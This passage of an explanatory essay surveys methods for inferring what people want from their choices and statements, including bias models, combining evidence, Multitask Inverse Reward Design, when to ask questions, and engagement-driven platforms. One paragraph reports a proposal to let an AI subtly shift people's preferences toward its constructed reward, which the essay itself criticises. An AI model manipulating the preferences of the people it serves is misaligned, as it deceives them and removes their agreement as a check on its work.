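Shah and colleagues conclude that a neural network loses more from imprecision than it gains from flexibility, since it reached only about 87 per cent where the exact calculation reached 98. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because the exact calculation did better only when its assumptions were roughly right. It scored only 9 per cent on people who were rational apart from Boltzmann noise, and averaged 72 per cent across everyone.

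Applying this to real people is harder. The researchers call it a strong assumption that someone has the same biases in every task. Alice may put off her taxes every year but have no trouble refusing cake. An observer also needs some reason to think that Alice actually has the goal assumed in a "known" task. For example, if she loses at chess to a child, she may not have been trying to win.

### What mistakes can reveal

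A person's weaknesses can help an algorithm learn their preferences. If Alice always took the dish she valued more, her choices would be the same whether she preferred cake by 1 point or by 100. Under the Boltzmann rule, how often she takes the other dish shows how strongly she prefers cake.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can reveal everything about a person's reward function in cases where perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the observer the correct model of each. For seven of the eight kinds, at least one degree of irrationality made the person's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was based on how people perceive gains and losses.

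One example is a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars, no matter how much they value speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road. The observer started with four equally likely reward functions. Watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the uncertainty, while watching the far-sighted one removed almost none.

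These benefits depend on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice, and the observer may wrongly conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The observer often did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. But it needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour alone can't provide that model. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they show a robot what they want, so that their bias is known in advance.

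Mistakes matter in a similar way when people are still discovering their own tastes. Suppose Alice is trying the dishes at a new café. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers, among other cases, an observer who knows only that, in the long run, she will do as well as if she had always ordered the best dish.

An observer can find a good dish for someone like Alice by recommending whatever she ordered last. The total loss from these recommendations exceeds the limit on Alice's own regret by at most one meal's worth. But the observer may never learn her other preferences. If she orders cake every day, she may love cake and care for nothing else, or she may like every dish equally. She has no regret in either case, so the observer can't tell the two apart, however long they watch.

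If Alice's choices follow the Boltzmann rule while her estimates of the dishes improve, she still orders her less favoured dishes now and then. Once she has tried every dish, the observer can estimate each one's value from the logarithm of how often she orders it. When Alice's total error grows only with the square root of the number of meals, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so the average error per meal shrinks. The guarantee is weakest for dishes she rarely orders. It also assumes that her estimates approach what she actually likes. If she were slowly becoming addicted to something, her later choices might be a worse guide than her early ones.

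### When the right model still isn't enough

If Alice doesn't discount exponentially, even an observer who knows exactly how she plans may be unable to tell what would be best for her, as in the gym example from Skalse and Abate. Suppose she discounts hyperbolically and naively, so she halves rewards that come one step later, divides those two steps away by three, and expects to stick to her plans. Compare two reward functions she might have:

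| | Buying a membership | Working out | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice values fitness | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Alice values membership | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Before she buys a membership, the Alice who values fitness plans to work out, and the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to her. The Alice who values membership plans to buy it and go home, which is also worth 1. At the gym, a workout is worth −16 + 15 = −1 to the first Alice, and also −1 to the second. Both Alices assign the same value to each choice, so under the Boltzmann rule with $k$ = 1, each would buy a membership 73 per cent of the time and, having bought it, work out 27 per cent of the time. Yet without discounting, the first would gain 13 by buying a membership and working out, while the second would do best to buy one and go home.

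The observer could offer a new choice, such as a membership that obliges her to work out. The Alice who values fitness wouldn't mind the obligation, because she expects to work out anyway, while the other Alice would rather avoid it. Her response would distinguish the two, but Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment, for any reward function a person might have, another produces the same behaviour but makes a different course of action best. Adding a choice creates a larger environment with other ambiguities. By contrast, if people discount exponentially and the observer knows the rate, the ambiguity that remains under the Boltzmann rule doesn't affect what is best for them.

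The theorem guarantees that a rival reward function exists, although it may be far-fetched. When the rivals are as ordinary as these two, the observer could ask Alice whether she wishes she had stayed to work out. Her answer is useful evidence if the observer assumes that she usually answers such questions truthfully. Observing a thousand more visits to the gym would not change the relative odds of the two reward functions.

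## How can two conflicting sources be combined into one reward?

Suppose an observer has heard Alice say once that she wants toast, and has watched her choose cake at nine meals and toast at one. The observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either dish. The observer trusts her to name her true favourite about 95 per cent of the time, so her statement favours toast by 20 to 1. The observer assumes she chooses the dish she prefers at 80 per cent of her meals. Each choice of cake then multiplies the odds for cake by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the one choice of toast divides them by 4. Together, the ten meals favour cake by $4^8$, or 65,536, to 1.

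If the two sources are independent, multiplying their ratios gives odds of 65,536/20, or about 3,277 to 1, that Alice prefers cake. Her choices outweigh her statement because she made ten choices and only one statement.

This calculation treats the meals as ten separate tests of her preference, but they may all have the same cause. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the whole record is habit, so that she takes cake 90 per cent of the time whatever she prefers. The meals then favour cake by only

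$$\frac{0.8\times(0.8^9\times 0.2)+0.2\times(0.9^9\times 0.1)}{0.8\times(0.2^9\times 0.8)+0.2\times(0.9^9\times 0.1)}\approx 3.8$$

The top line is the probability of her ten meals if she prefers cake, and the bottom line is their probability if she prefers toast. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that she would say "toast" whatever she prefers. Her statement then favours toast by

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.952+0.2}{0.8\times 0.048+0.2}\approx 4.0$$

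The two ratios almost cancel, leaving a 52 per cent chance that she prefers toast.

A modest doubt about where the evidence came from has cut its strength from 65,536:1 to less than 4:1. If a source has a 20 per cent chance of being worthless, and a worthless source would produce the same evidence just as easily, that evidence can never favour a conclusion by more than 5:1. More meals don't help. If Alice eats cake at ninety meals out of a hundred, the ratio falls from 3.8:1 to 1.1:1, because that record is much more likely under habit than under an 80 per cent preference. The conflict between the sources also tells the observer about the sources themselves. After the ten meals and the statement, the probability of habit has risen from 20 to about 65 per cent, and the probability that she would say "toast" regardless has risen from 20 to about 51 per cent.

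The 20 per cent figures are assumptions, and the answer depends on them. If the chance of habit is only 5 per cent, the combined odds favour cake by about 3.5 to 1. If the chance of habit is 20 per cent but the chance of an automatic "toast" is only 5 per cent, the odds favour toast by about 2.7 to 1. Watching Alice for longer won't settle these figures, since behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes.

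### One formula for many kinds of evidence

The same multiplication works for more than words and meals. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human behaviour as a "reward-rational choice", an approximately rational choice from a set of options that the person may never have listed. For a series of such choices $c_1,\dots,c_n$, they multiply one Boltzmann term for each:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{k_i\,r(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c\in C_i}e^{k_i\,r(\psi_i(c))}}$$

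Here $C_i$ is the set of things the person could have done on that occasion, $\psi_i$ is the grounding function that links each one to a course of action, and $k_i$ measures how reliable that kind of evidence is.

Most of the effort goes into identifying what else the person could have chosen. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. If nobody has walked on a carpet beside a paved path, people have presumably been choosing the path. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by staying still, but a speaker who wanted that would probably have said so. The type of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. If they switch the robot off when they could have made a small correction, its plan was probably very bad.

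*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper on choosing informative feedback, still uses this framework to model several kinds of feedback, and it selects examples from more than one environment. Using more than one environment matters because two sources can leave the same question open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if each of two sources rules out some reward functions that the other allows, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. But it adds that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities in a single environment. An observer may therefore learn more from watching Alice at a second café, where the toast is better or the cake is hidden, than from adding another kind of feedback at the first.

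The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, which fails if Alice praises toast and orders it in front of the same friends. It also models each source's errors only as noise, with a separate amount for each source, so it can give her words less weight but can't treat them as evidence for the opposite.

### Shared preferences, different amounts of noise

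Economists have been combining what people say with what they do since about 1990, mostly to value things such as lakes and rivers. One reason is that the features of real places can occur together. If every lake with a good beach also has clean water, economists can't tell from visits which of the two people care about. They can separate the two with a survey that includes a hypothetical lake with a good beach and dirty water.

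Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams (1992), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities*, combined survey choices with actual trips in southern Alberta. In the survey, 413 people chose between imaginary places for swimming, fishing or boating. The researchers also recorded where people from the same sample had gone in August 1991, which gave 730 usable trips. Each kilometre of distance lowered a site's score by 0.007 in the survey and by 0.028 for actual trips, as if people minded driving four times as much when they actually travelled.

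Noise can produce the same gap. The observer sees only how sharply choices respond to differences in value, so if survey answers are noisier, every feature will seem to matter less. Adamowicz and his co-authors therefore gave both sources the same values $V$ but a separate scale $\mu$ for each:

$$P_{\text{source}}(i)=\frac{e^{\mu_{\text{source}}V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_{\text{source}}V_j}}$$

Only the ratio of the two scales can be estimated from the data, so one scale was set to 1. With the scales allowed to differ, a test could not reject the hypothesis that both sources reflected the same preferences, although the test involved only two restrictions. The hypothesis that the sources were equally noisy was firmly rejected.

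They then used the model to value a plan that would change river flows. For people in one area, the estimate was $0.46 per visit based on actual trips and $4.29 based on the survey. The joint model's estimate was $0.21, lower than either. A joint estimate doesn't have to fall between the two separate ones, because each source affects what the model infers from the other.

A separate scale for each source helps when people's words and choices express the same preference with different strength. But Alice's words and choices conflict. If she says she prefers toast to cake but chooses cake over toast, no pair of positive scales can make the same values fit both.

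### When the sources fail the test

Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, found a conflict that noise couldn't explain. They analysed 278 households in north central Iowa, which had made an average of 8.2 trips to nearby wetlands in a year. The households said they would have gone 2.7 times if each trip had cost more, by $27 on average. The two sources were about equally noisy, but price had a much weaker effect in the hypothetical answers. The estimated average value of the visits was $265 based on those answers, compared with $100 based on actual trips.

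The researchers first allowed the noise to differ between the two sources, then allowed for people ignoring their budgets when they answered, and then for errors in the researchers' estimates of trip costs. The data were inconsistent with all of these versions, and with the version in which both sources agreed completely.

Azevedo and colleagues point out that economists interpret such a result according to what they already believe. "RP-lovers", who trust revealed preferences, see proof that surveys don't work and use the $100. "SP-lovers", who trust stated preferences, blame the travel-cost estimates and use the $265. "Agnostics" expect the two sources to differ, since each is supposed to correct the other, but still fit one set of preferences to both, which gives $197.

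The agnostic position is to combine the sources whether or not they agree, so no result could count against combining them. A combined model can still be the most useful one available. But once the data have rejected it, its margin of error covers only sampling error, not the possibility that one source is systematically wrong.

Another approach is to let people differ. Herriges and a co-author later fitted a latent-class model, which assumes that the population contains hidden groups, to surveys of Canadian moose hunters. In one group, a hunter's answers and actual trips reflect the same preferences, while in the other they reflect different ones. If $s$ is the share of consistent people, the likelihood of one person's data is

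$$L_i = s\,L_i^{\text{consistent}} + (1-s)\,L_i^{\text{inconsistent}}$$

This has the same form as the calculation that allowed for Alice's habit, except that the data determine $s$. The consistent share was about half in Alberta and a third in Saskatchewan. With hundreds of hunters, the researchers could estimate how common conflicts are, which an observer of Alice alone cannot do. But they still had to choose which source to use when valuing a hunting site for the inconsistent group, and they chose actual trips.

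### Using words to sort people

People's words can be useful even if we don't take them at face value. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use what people say to find out what kind of person is choosing. They imagine asking job-seekers how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One says 90 per cent for every job, and another says 90 per cent if the pay is high and 10 per cent otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but they clearly differ in how much they care about pay.

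Méango and his co-authors apply this to the effect of poor health on work. Simply comparing healthy and unhealthy people could mislead, because someone who is careless about their health may also have a different attitude to work. The researchers instead compare people who gave the same answers about what they would do in good and in poor health. They then average over the answers found in the whole population:

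$$\mu(x)=\int E[D\mid X=x,\,P=p]\;dF(p)$$

$D$ is 1 if the person makes the choice in question and 0 if not, $X$ is their actual health, and $P$ is the set of answers they gave earlier. The answers can be biased, but the method works only if they reveal every hidden trait that affects both the person's health and their choice.

Often one dataset contains the answers and another contains the choices, with no way to match individuals, so researchers can find only a range. Suppose half the population is keen on work, but only 20 per cent of people in poor health are. Half of those in poor health are out of work, and nobody knows how many of that half are keen. If all the keen people in poor health are out of work, then so are 37.5 per cent of those in poor health who aren't keen, and 69 per cent of the whole population would be out of work if everyone were in poor health. If none of the keen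 ones are out of work, that figure is 31 per cent, and the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

In data on older Americans, people's predictions implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their behaviour two years later showed a smaller effect, and the estimate combining both sources was close to the behavioural one. Méango and colleagues conclude that errors in people's predictions probably mattered more here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

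This method aims to predict choices, so it treats what people do as the correct answer. If Alice eats cake against her better judgement, her words could help the method predict when she will do so again. An assistant choosing what to bring her still has to decide whether her words or her choices should take priority, or find a way to act without deciding.

### What averaging does

Krasheninnikov and colleagues take the second approach. They start after one algorithm has confidently inferred a reward function from Alice's words and another has just as confidently inferred a different one from her choices. If an observer combines these results using Bayes' rule, every candidate reward function gets an extremely low probability, because each conflicts with at least one result. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, the observer becomes confident in whichever candidate happened to conflict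 least.

The obvious alternative is to average the two reward functions. In the paper's example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, so the reward function from her words subtracts 1 for each dollar and 9 for each hour. She has usually booked cheap flights, so the reward function from her choices subtracts 9 for each dollar and 1 for each hour.

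| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The average favours the five-hour flight for $2, which neither source recommended. It might be a good compromise, but the assistant has no particular reason to think so. The average is also a single reward function with no uncertainty, so the assistant books the flight without asking.

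The result also depends on arbitrary units. Doubling every score in the column from her words doesn't change that column's ranking, but the $6 flight now has the highest average. Multiplying the column by ten gives the $9 flight the highest average.

Averaging can even lose something both sources agree on. Suppose one café serves excellent toast, another serves excellent cake, and neither uses nuts. A third serves fairly good versions of both, but with nuts in everything. Alice is allergic to nuts, which neither reward function takes into account. Maximizing either one alone would still lead her to a café without nuts, but maximizing their average would lead her to the third.

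### Four things to want from a combination

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a spread of reward functions that an assistant can use while it learns more. They assume that a reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of a situation, such as price or duration. They then set out four desirable properties:

1. **Every mix of weights.** If each source may have got a few weights wrong, the truth could take its price weight from Alice's words and its duration weight from her choices. The spread should include all such mixes.
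2. **Intermediate trade-offs.** The spread should include reward functions that would choose each of the four flights, so that the assistant has a reason to ask how much an hour is worth to her.
3. **Agreement.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the spread should lead to it too. In the strictest form, this applies to each feature separately, so if both lead to cafés without nuts, every reward function in the spread should as well.
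4. **Balance.** The behaviour recommended by her words and the behaviour recommended by her choices should come up about equally often. A source shouldn't win just because its numbers are larger.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviour that the two reward functions produce rather than their numbers. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random number $b$ between 0 and 1.
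2. Simulate a set of episodes. In each one, an agent pursues the reward function from Alice's words with probability $b$, and otherwise pursues the one from her choices.
3. Pretend that a single person produced all these episodes, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains them.
4. Keep that reward function, and repeat with a new $b$ until there are enough to form a spread.

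Step 3 uses the maximal causal entropy model of partly random behaviour, which has a convenient property. An agent that pursues the inferred reward function collects, on average, the same amount of each feature as the agents in the simulated episodes did. If $F(\theta)$ is the list of those amounts for an agent pursuing $\theta$, then every reward function in the spread satisfies

$$F(\theta)=b\,F(\theta_{\text{words}})+(1-b)\,F(\theta_{\text{choices}})$$

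for some $b$ between 0 and 1. The guarantee follows directly. Alice's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, so what she gets from $\theta$ is a weighted average of what she would get from the two inputs, and an average can't be lower than the lower of them. If following her words would give her 10 and following her choices would give her 4, any reward function in the spread gives her at least 4. By the same reasoning, none gives her more than 10.

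The guarantee holds only in the simulated environment, and only if the agent plans with the same degree of randomness. It also doesn't protect Alice when both inputs are bad. If they would give her 1 and 2, she gets something between 1 and 2, even if a better option was available.

The flight example shows how much the inferred reward depends on the environment. Suppose half the simulated trips take the $1 flight and half take the $9 one. With one weight for dollars and one for hours, those two flights can tie and beat the other two only if both weights are positive and equal. MIRD would therefore infer that Alice likes spending money and taking long flights. This reward still meets the guarantee among these four flights, but if an airline added a 20-hour flight for $20, the assistant would book it.

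A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") covers more possibilities. In step 2, its agents pursue every mix of weights from the two inputs, not just the inputs themselves. For the flights, this adds agents that care equally about a dollar and an hour, which choose the $2 flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods:

| Method | Keeps what the sources agree on | Every mix of weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
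|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | If they agree on all behaviour | No | No | No |
| Treat both as the truth plus bell-curve error | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| All weighted averages of the two | If they agree on all behaviour | No | No | Roughly |
| All weighted averages of the mixes | If every mix agrees | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Each mix equally likely | If every mix agrees | Yes | No | Yes |
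| MIRD | For each feature separately | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | If every mix agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method has all four properties in their strictest form, and the cooking tests show why.

### Dough, cake and pasta

The tests take place in a small simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough and then dough into cake or avocado toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. The agent avoids actions that would leave it unable to score well under a reward function to which it still assigns some probability.

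In one test, the first input values cake at 3, toast at 0 and pasta at 1, and the second values cake at 0, toast at 3 and pasta at 1. MIRD makes dough, because the best meal under each input is made from dough. MIRD-IF leaves the flour alone, because it also gives weight to a reward that combines the first input's 0 for toast with the second's 0 for cake, which would make pasta the best meal.

Either response can be right. If at least one input is correct, the pasta is a distraction and the agent should make the dough. If each input overrates the dish it ranks highest, making dough rules out the pasta, the only meal worth having. Inferring more from what the sources agree on makes a method more vulnerable when both are wrong, but a method that guards against more errors gets less done.

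A wide spread in the combined estimate can make an assistant useless even when its sources agree. In another test, a hand-written input gives cake a reward of 1, and a second input gives it about 0.1. The second comes from an algorithm that inferred from a cake in the kitchen that somebody had wanted one. The agent bakes another cake under every method except the one that assumes bell-curve errors. That method's estimate has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a chance of about 22 per cent that cake is bad, so the agent never bakes it.

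The last test checks balance between an input that gives toast a reward of 1 and another that gives cake a reward from 0.01 to 0.7. The best response is to make dough and then stop. Adding the inputs always leads to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF lead to toast least often, but they sometimes do nothing because the inferred reward function can wrongly assign a negative value to dough. MIRD does better than MIRD-IF on this test, as MIRD-IF leans towards toast because two of the four mixes favour toast and only one favours cake.

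These 2021 results come from a toy kitchen whose rules the agent knew completely, with five runs of each qualitative test. The researchers didn't test whether the spread of reward functions helps an assistant choose good questions. MIRD also has to run inverse reinforcement learning once for every reward function in the spread, which they expect to take too much computation in realistic settings.

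### Newer methods

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) returns to multiplying likelihoods and makes the calculation fast enough for larger problems. Its algorithm learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and the moments when a supervisor stops the agent, with a separate model of how people give each kind of feedback. A neural network estimates the reward of each action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the algorithm trains the network to fit all the feedback together. Nobody has to set the weight of a rating relative to a demonstration by hand, though the noise assumed in each source still affects that weight.

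A score of 0 meant acting at random, and 100 meant acting on the true reward. On a grid with a cliff, averaging separately learned reward functions scored 55, while learning from all four kinds of feedback together scored 100. Some of the benefit came from having more feedback. When the total amount of feedback was fixed, putting it all into one informative source often worked better on the small grids than dividing it among several.

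Baur and colleagues also corrupted the feedback, for instance by making it noisier than the algorithm assumed. On two of the grids, performance stayed at or above 90 per cent of its original level when they corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops. It fell to between 38 and 50 per cent when they corrupted the demonstrations, about as low as when they corrupted everything at once. Alice's meals are demonstrations, so an error in the model of her choices might do the most harm.

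All this feedback was simulated, and the corruption was mostly extra noise. Habit and temptation push Alice's choices in one direction, which is harder to correct. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows each source to deviate from an ideal judge but limits the total deviation over time. If Alice is 10 percentage points too likely to praise toast every time someone asks, her total deviation grows by 0.1 per question, reaching 10 after a hundred questions and 100 after a thousand. A fixed limit therefore suits a source that is occasionally wrong better than one that is always wrong in the same way.

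### Building a reward from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the impossibility result with Mindermann, has proposed a more ambitious approach that starts from partial preferences. These compare two situations in a person's mental picture of the world while holding everything else fixed. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is an example. He makes the normative assumption that these comparisons are the person's preferences, so he doesn't have to infer preferences from behaviour alone.

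The procedure first collects partial preferences, mostly through short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It weights each one by how strongly the person holds it, groups similar ones and extends them to new situations. It then puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Along the way, it adjusts the weights according to the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer.

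Suppose Alice's liking for sweet food favours cake with a weight of 3, and her concern for her health favours toast with a weight of 2. These weights alone favour cake. On reflection, though, she wishes she cared less about sweet things, and this wish reduces the first weight by an amount that depends on how strong it is. If the wish is strong enough to halve the weight, toast wins by 2 to 1.5. If it is vague and reduces the weight by only a tenth, cake still wins by 2.7 to 2.

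This gives Alice some say in how to resolve her own conflict, which neither averaging nor MIRD does. But the result depends on the weights, and nobody knows how to read them from a brain or put a craving and a principle on the same scale. Armstrong accepts that the resulting reward function is constructed, so there is no true one to check it against. He hopes that many reasonable versions of the procedure would avoid disastrous outcomes, because a person's strong objections to those outcomes are among the preferences it adds up.

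He also expects people to resist being told what they really want. He suggests involving them in building the result, and considers letting the AI subtly shift their preferences towards it if the result seems safe enough. Shifting their preferences would undermine the method, because Alice's agreement would no longer be evidence that the AI had described her preferences correctly.

### When to ask

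An assistant that is unsure what Alice wants can act on its best guess, wait, or ask her. Suppose the right dish is worth 1 to her and the wrong dish is worth 0. With a 52 per cent chance that she prefers toast, bringing toast is worth 0.52 on average. If a private question would get the right answer 90 per cent of the time, asking first raises this to 0.90, so the question is worth asking unless the interruption reduces that value by more than 0.38.

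An assistant that had simply multiplied the evidence would put the odds that she preferred cake at 3,277 to 1. It would expect even a perfect answer to be worth only 0.0003, so it would hardly ever ask. Overconfidence therefore leads the assistant to a bad guess and also removes its reason to check.

What to ask matters as well. Jeon and colleagues suggest picking the kind of feedback $i$ that is expected to provide the most information:

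$$i^*=\arg\max_i\; E\left[\log\frac{P(c_i\mid r)}{P(c_i)}\right]$$

The ratio is the probability of an answer under a particular reward function divided by its overall probability. If Alice would say "toast" in front of her friends no matter what she wanted, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and her answer gives no information about what she wants. In the experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling details.

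Information isn't valuable for its own sake, though. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine a household robot that insists on learning how its owners want their walls painted before it will bake a cake. They think a good question should be relevant to the task and come at the right time, and their rule for keeping options open suggests when that is. For each possible action $a$, the agent calculates how much worse it could do afterwards, compared with doing nothing, under each reward function it still considers possible:

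$$\text{Impact}(a)=E_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(\text{nothing})-Q_r(a),\,0\big)\big]$$

$Q_r(a)$ is the total reward the agent expects under $r$ if it takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards. The agent picks the action that maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the action's impact.

Suppose cake and toast are equally likely to be what Alice wants, the right one is worth 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Turning the dough into toast is worth 0.5 on average, but it has a 0.5 chance of losing 1 because she wants cake, so its impact is also 0.5 and its score is 0. Making dough from the flour has no impact, since the agent can still make either dish, and its score is 0.5. The agent therefore makes the dough and stops, at which point it should ask Alice which dish she wants. This method penalises only the step that removes an option. Earlier methods penalised a whole plan if it would end in something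 irreversible, which might have kept the agent from making the dough.

The assistant should ask a question that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. If it suspects both habit and politeness, it could ask Alice to order tomorrow's lunch tonight, when she is alone with no cake in sight. She would probably order cake if she loves it, but might order toast if she eats cake out of habit. An observer who thinks her choice at the counter has more authority would put both dishes in front of her tomorrow, in a café she has never visited, and see which she takes.

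## What happens when AI systems learn from clicks, ratings and instructions?

An assistant that asks Alice a private question gets unusually good evidence, but most AI systems learn from evidence that is easier to collect. A video app records what she watches and for how long. A chatbot's developers collect her ratings of its replies. An AI agent, a program that acts on her behalf, works from the instructions she types. Her clicks are choices, like her meals, while her instructions and ratings are statements, though she rates a reply about as quickly as she picks up a slice of cake.

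*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that attempts to align AI systems with people rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the training of language models on human feedback to the economic theory of revealed preference. If that theory's assumptions are right, this training should produce systems that serve human values. Clicks are a hard test of those assumptions because the company that collects the clicks also decides what people see next.

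### A user with two systems

At a party, a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to explain why many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. They show that the company behind a platform can fail to make its users happy even if that is its only goal.

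Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate, forward-looking "system 2". Suppose Alice opens a video app. While she is interested, each video is worth $\bar v$ to her on average, but to watch it she gives up $W$, the value of what she could have done with the time. After each video, she stays interested with probability $q$, the span of the content. Once she loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her, but she still gives up $W$ for each one she watches.

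If system 1 played no part, she would leave at that point. But after each video, with probability $p$, she watches the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness.

A session therefore has two phases. The first ends after each video with probability $1-q$, so it lasts $1/(1-q)$ steps on average. The second lasts for as long as impulse carries her on. It may last no time at all, since the pull can fail at the first opportunity to leave, and its average length is $p/(1-p)$. Adding the phases gives the average number of steps $T$ and what the session is worth to system 2, $S$:

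$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose $\bar v$ is 3 and $W$ is 1, so that each useful step brings Alice a net gain of 2 and each useless one a loss of 1.

| Span $q$ | Pull $p$ | Average steps | Worth to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | −5 |

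If the company replaces the content in the first row with that in the last, her sessions more than double in length, but their value to her falls from 10 to −5. A company that measures success by engagement, meaning how long people stay, would count this as a large improvement.

The last row needs the further assumption that Alice misjudges what a session will be worth. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees a session's worth, so she would stay away from a session worth −5. But if, for example, she thought the pull was 0.75 when it was really 0.9, she would expect a session to be worth 1 and would open the app. Such a mistake is plausible, since the gym members studied by Carrera and colleagues were only partly aware of their own present bias.

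Even without such mistakes, the company can be badly misled. The first and third rows both give an average session of five steps, but one is worth ten times as much to her as the other.

### Engagement up, then nothing

Suppose the company experiments with its content, happens to change only the pull, and keeps whatever lengthens sessions. With span at 0.5, raising the pull from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the average session from two steps to six but lowers its value to Alice from 4 to 0. If the pull rises above 0.8, she stops opening the app and her engagement drops to zero.

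Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any starting values at which the content is worth watching. If only the pull varies, the content that maximises engagement is worth exactly nothing to the user. They connect the sudden drop to people who use a platform heavily and then announce that they are deleting their accounts. This baffles the company, because every earlier change had seemed to please these users.

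Changing the company's motives wouldn't solve the problem. The paper describes a hypothetical browser plugin that re-ranks a platform's content purely for the user's benefit. If the plugin has only the record of what the user watched, it has to put the most engaging content first, like the platform.

Pull isn't always bad, however, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each video's value rises with its pull, from 3 when the pull is 0 towards 5 as the pull approaches 1, with span still at 0.5. Raising the pull from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the average session from two steps to three and raises its value from 4 to 5. Up to that point, the company also increases a session's value by following engagement. But engagement keeps rising until the pull reaches about 0.88, where the average session lasts nine and a half steps and has a value of 0.

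Session length can mislead even if Alice has no impulsive side. Content with a span of 0.9 and a net gain of 0.5 per step would keep her for ten steps and be worth 5 to her. The content in the first row of the table keeps her for half as long but is worth twice as much. Staying is a good choice for her in both cases, but the company is wrong to treat the length of her stay as the size of the benefit.

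### What else the company could look at

In this model, the decision to open the app is better evidence of Alice's preferences than the decision to stay, because system 2 always decides whether to open it but often doesn't decide whether to stay. But opening the app shows only that Alice expects the session to be worth more than nothing, not whether she expects it to be worth 1 or 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a small amount of other data would help. For example, the company could ask a few users how many of the videos they had just watched were worth their time. In the first row of the table, an honest user would say five out of five on average, and in the third row two out of five. These answers may be unreliable for the usual reasons, but the difference is large enough to detect even with a good deal of noise.

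The app's design also matters. Suppose a pause after each video gives Alice time to consider leaving and so removes the pull. In the third row, her sessions would shrink from five steps to two, and their value would rise from 1 to 4. In the first row, the pause would only irritate her. The paper makes the same point about autoplay, which is harmless with some content and harmful with other content. So a company can't judge such a feature without knowing what content it will show.

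Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. The participants didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If time spent on a platform measured its benefit, giving up that time should have made people clearly worse off. One possible explanation is that impulse drew people to social media against their judgement, but the result could also mean that they had no such conflict and simply found something else to do that was about as good.

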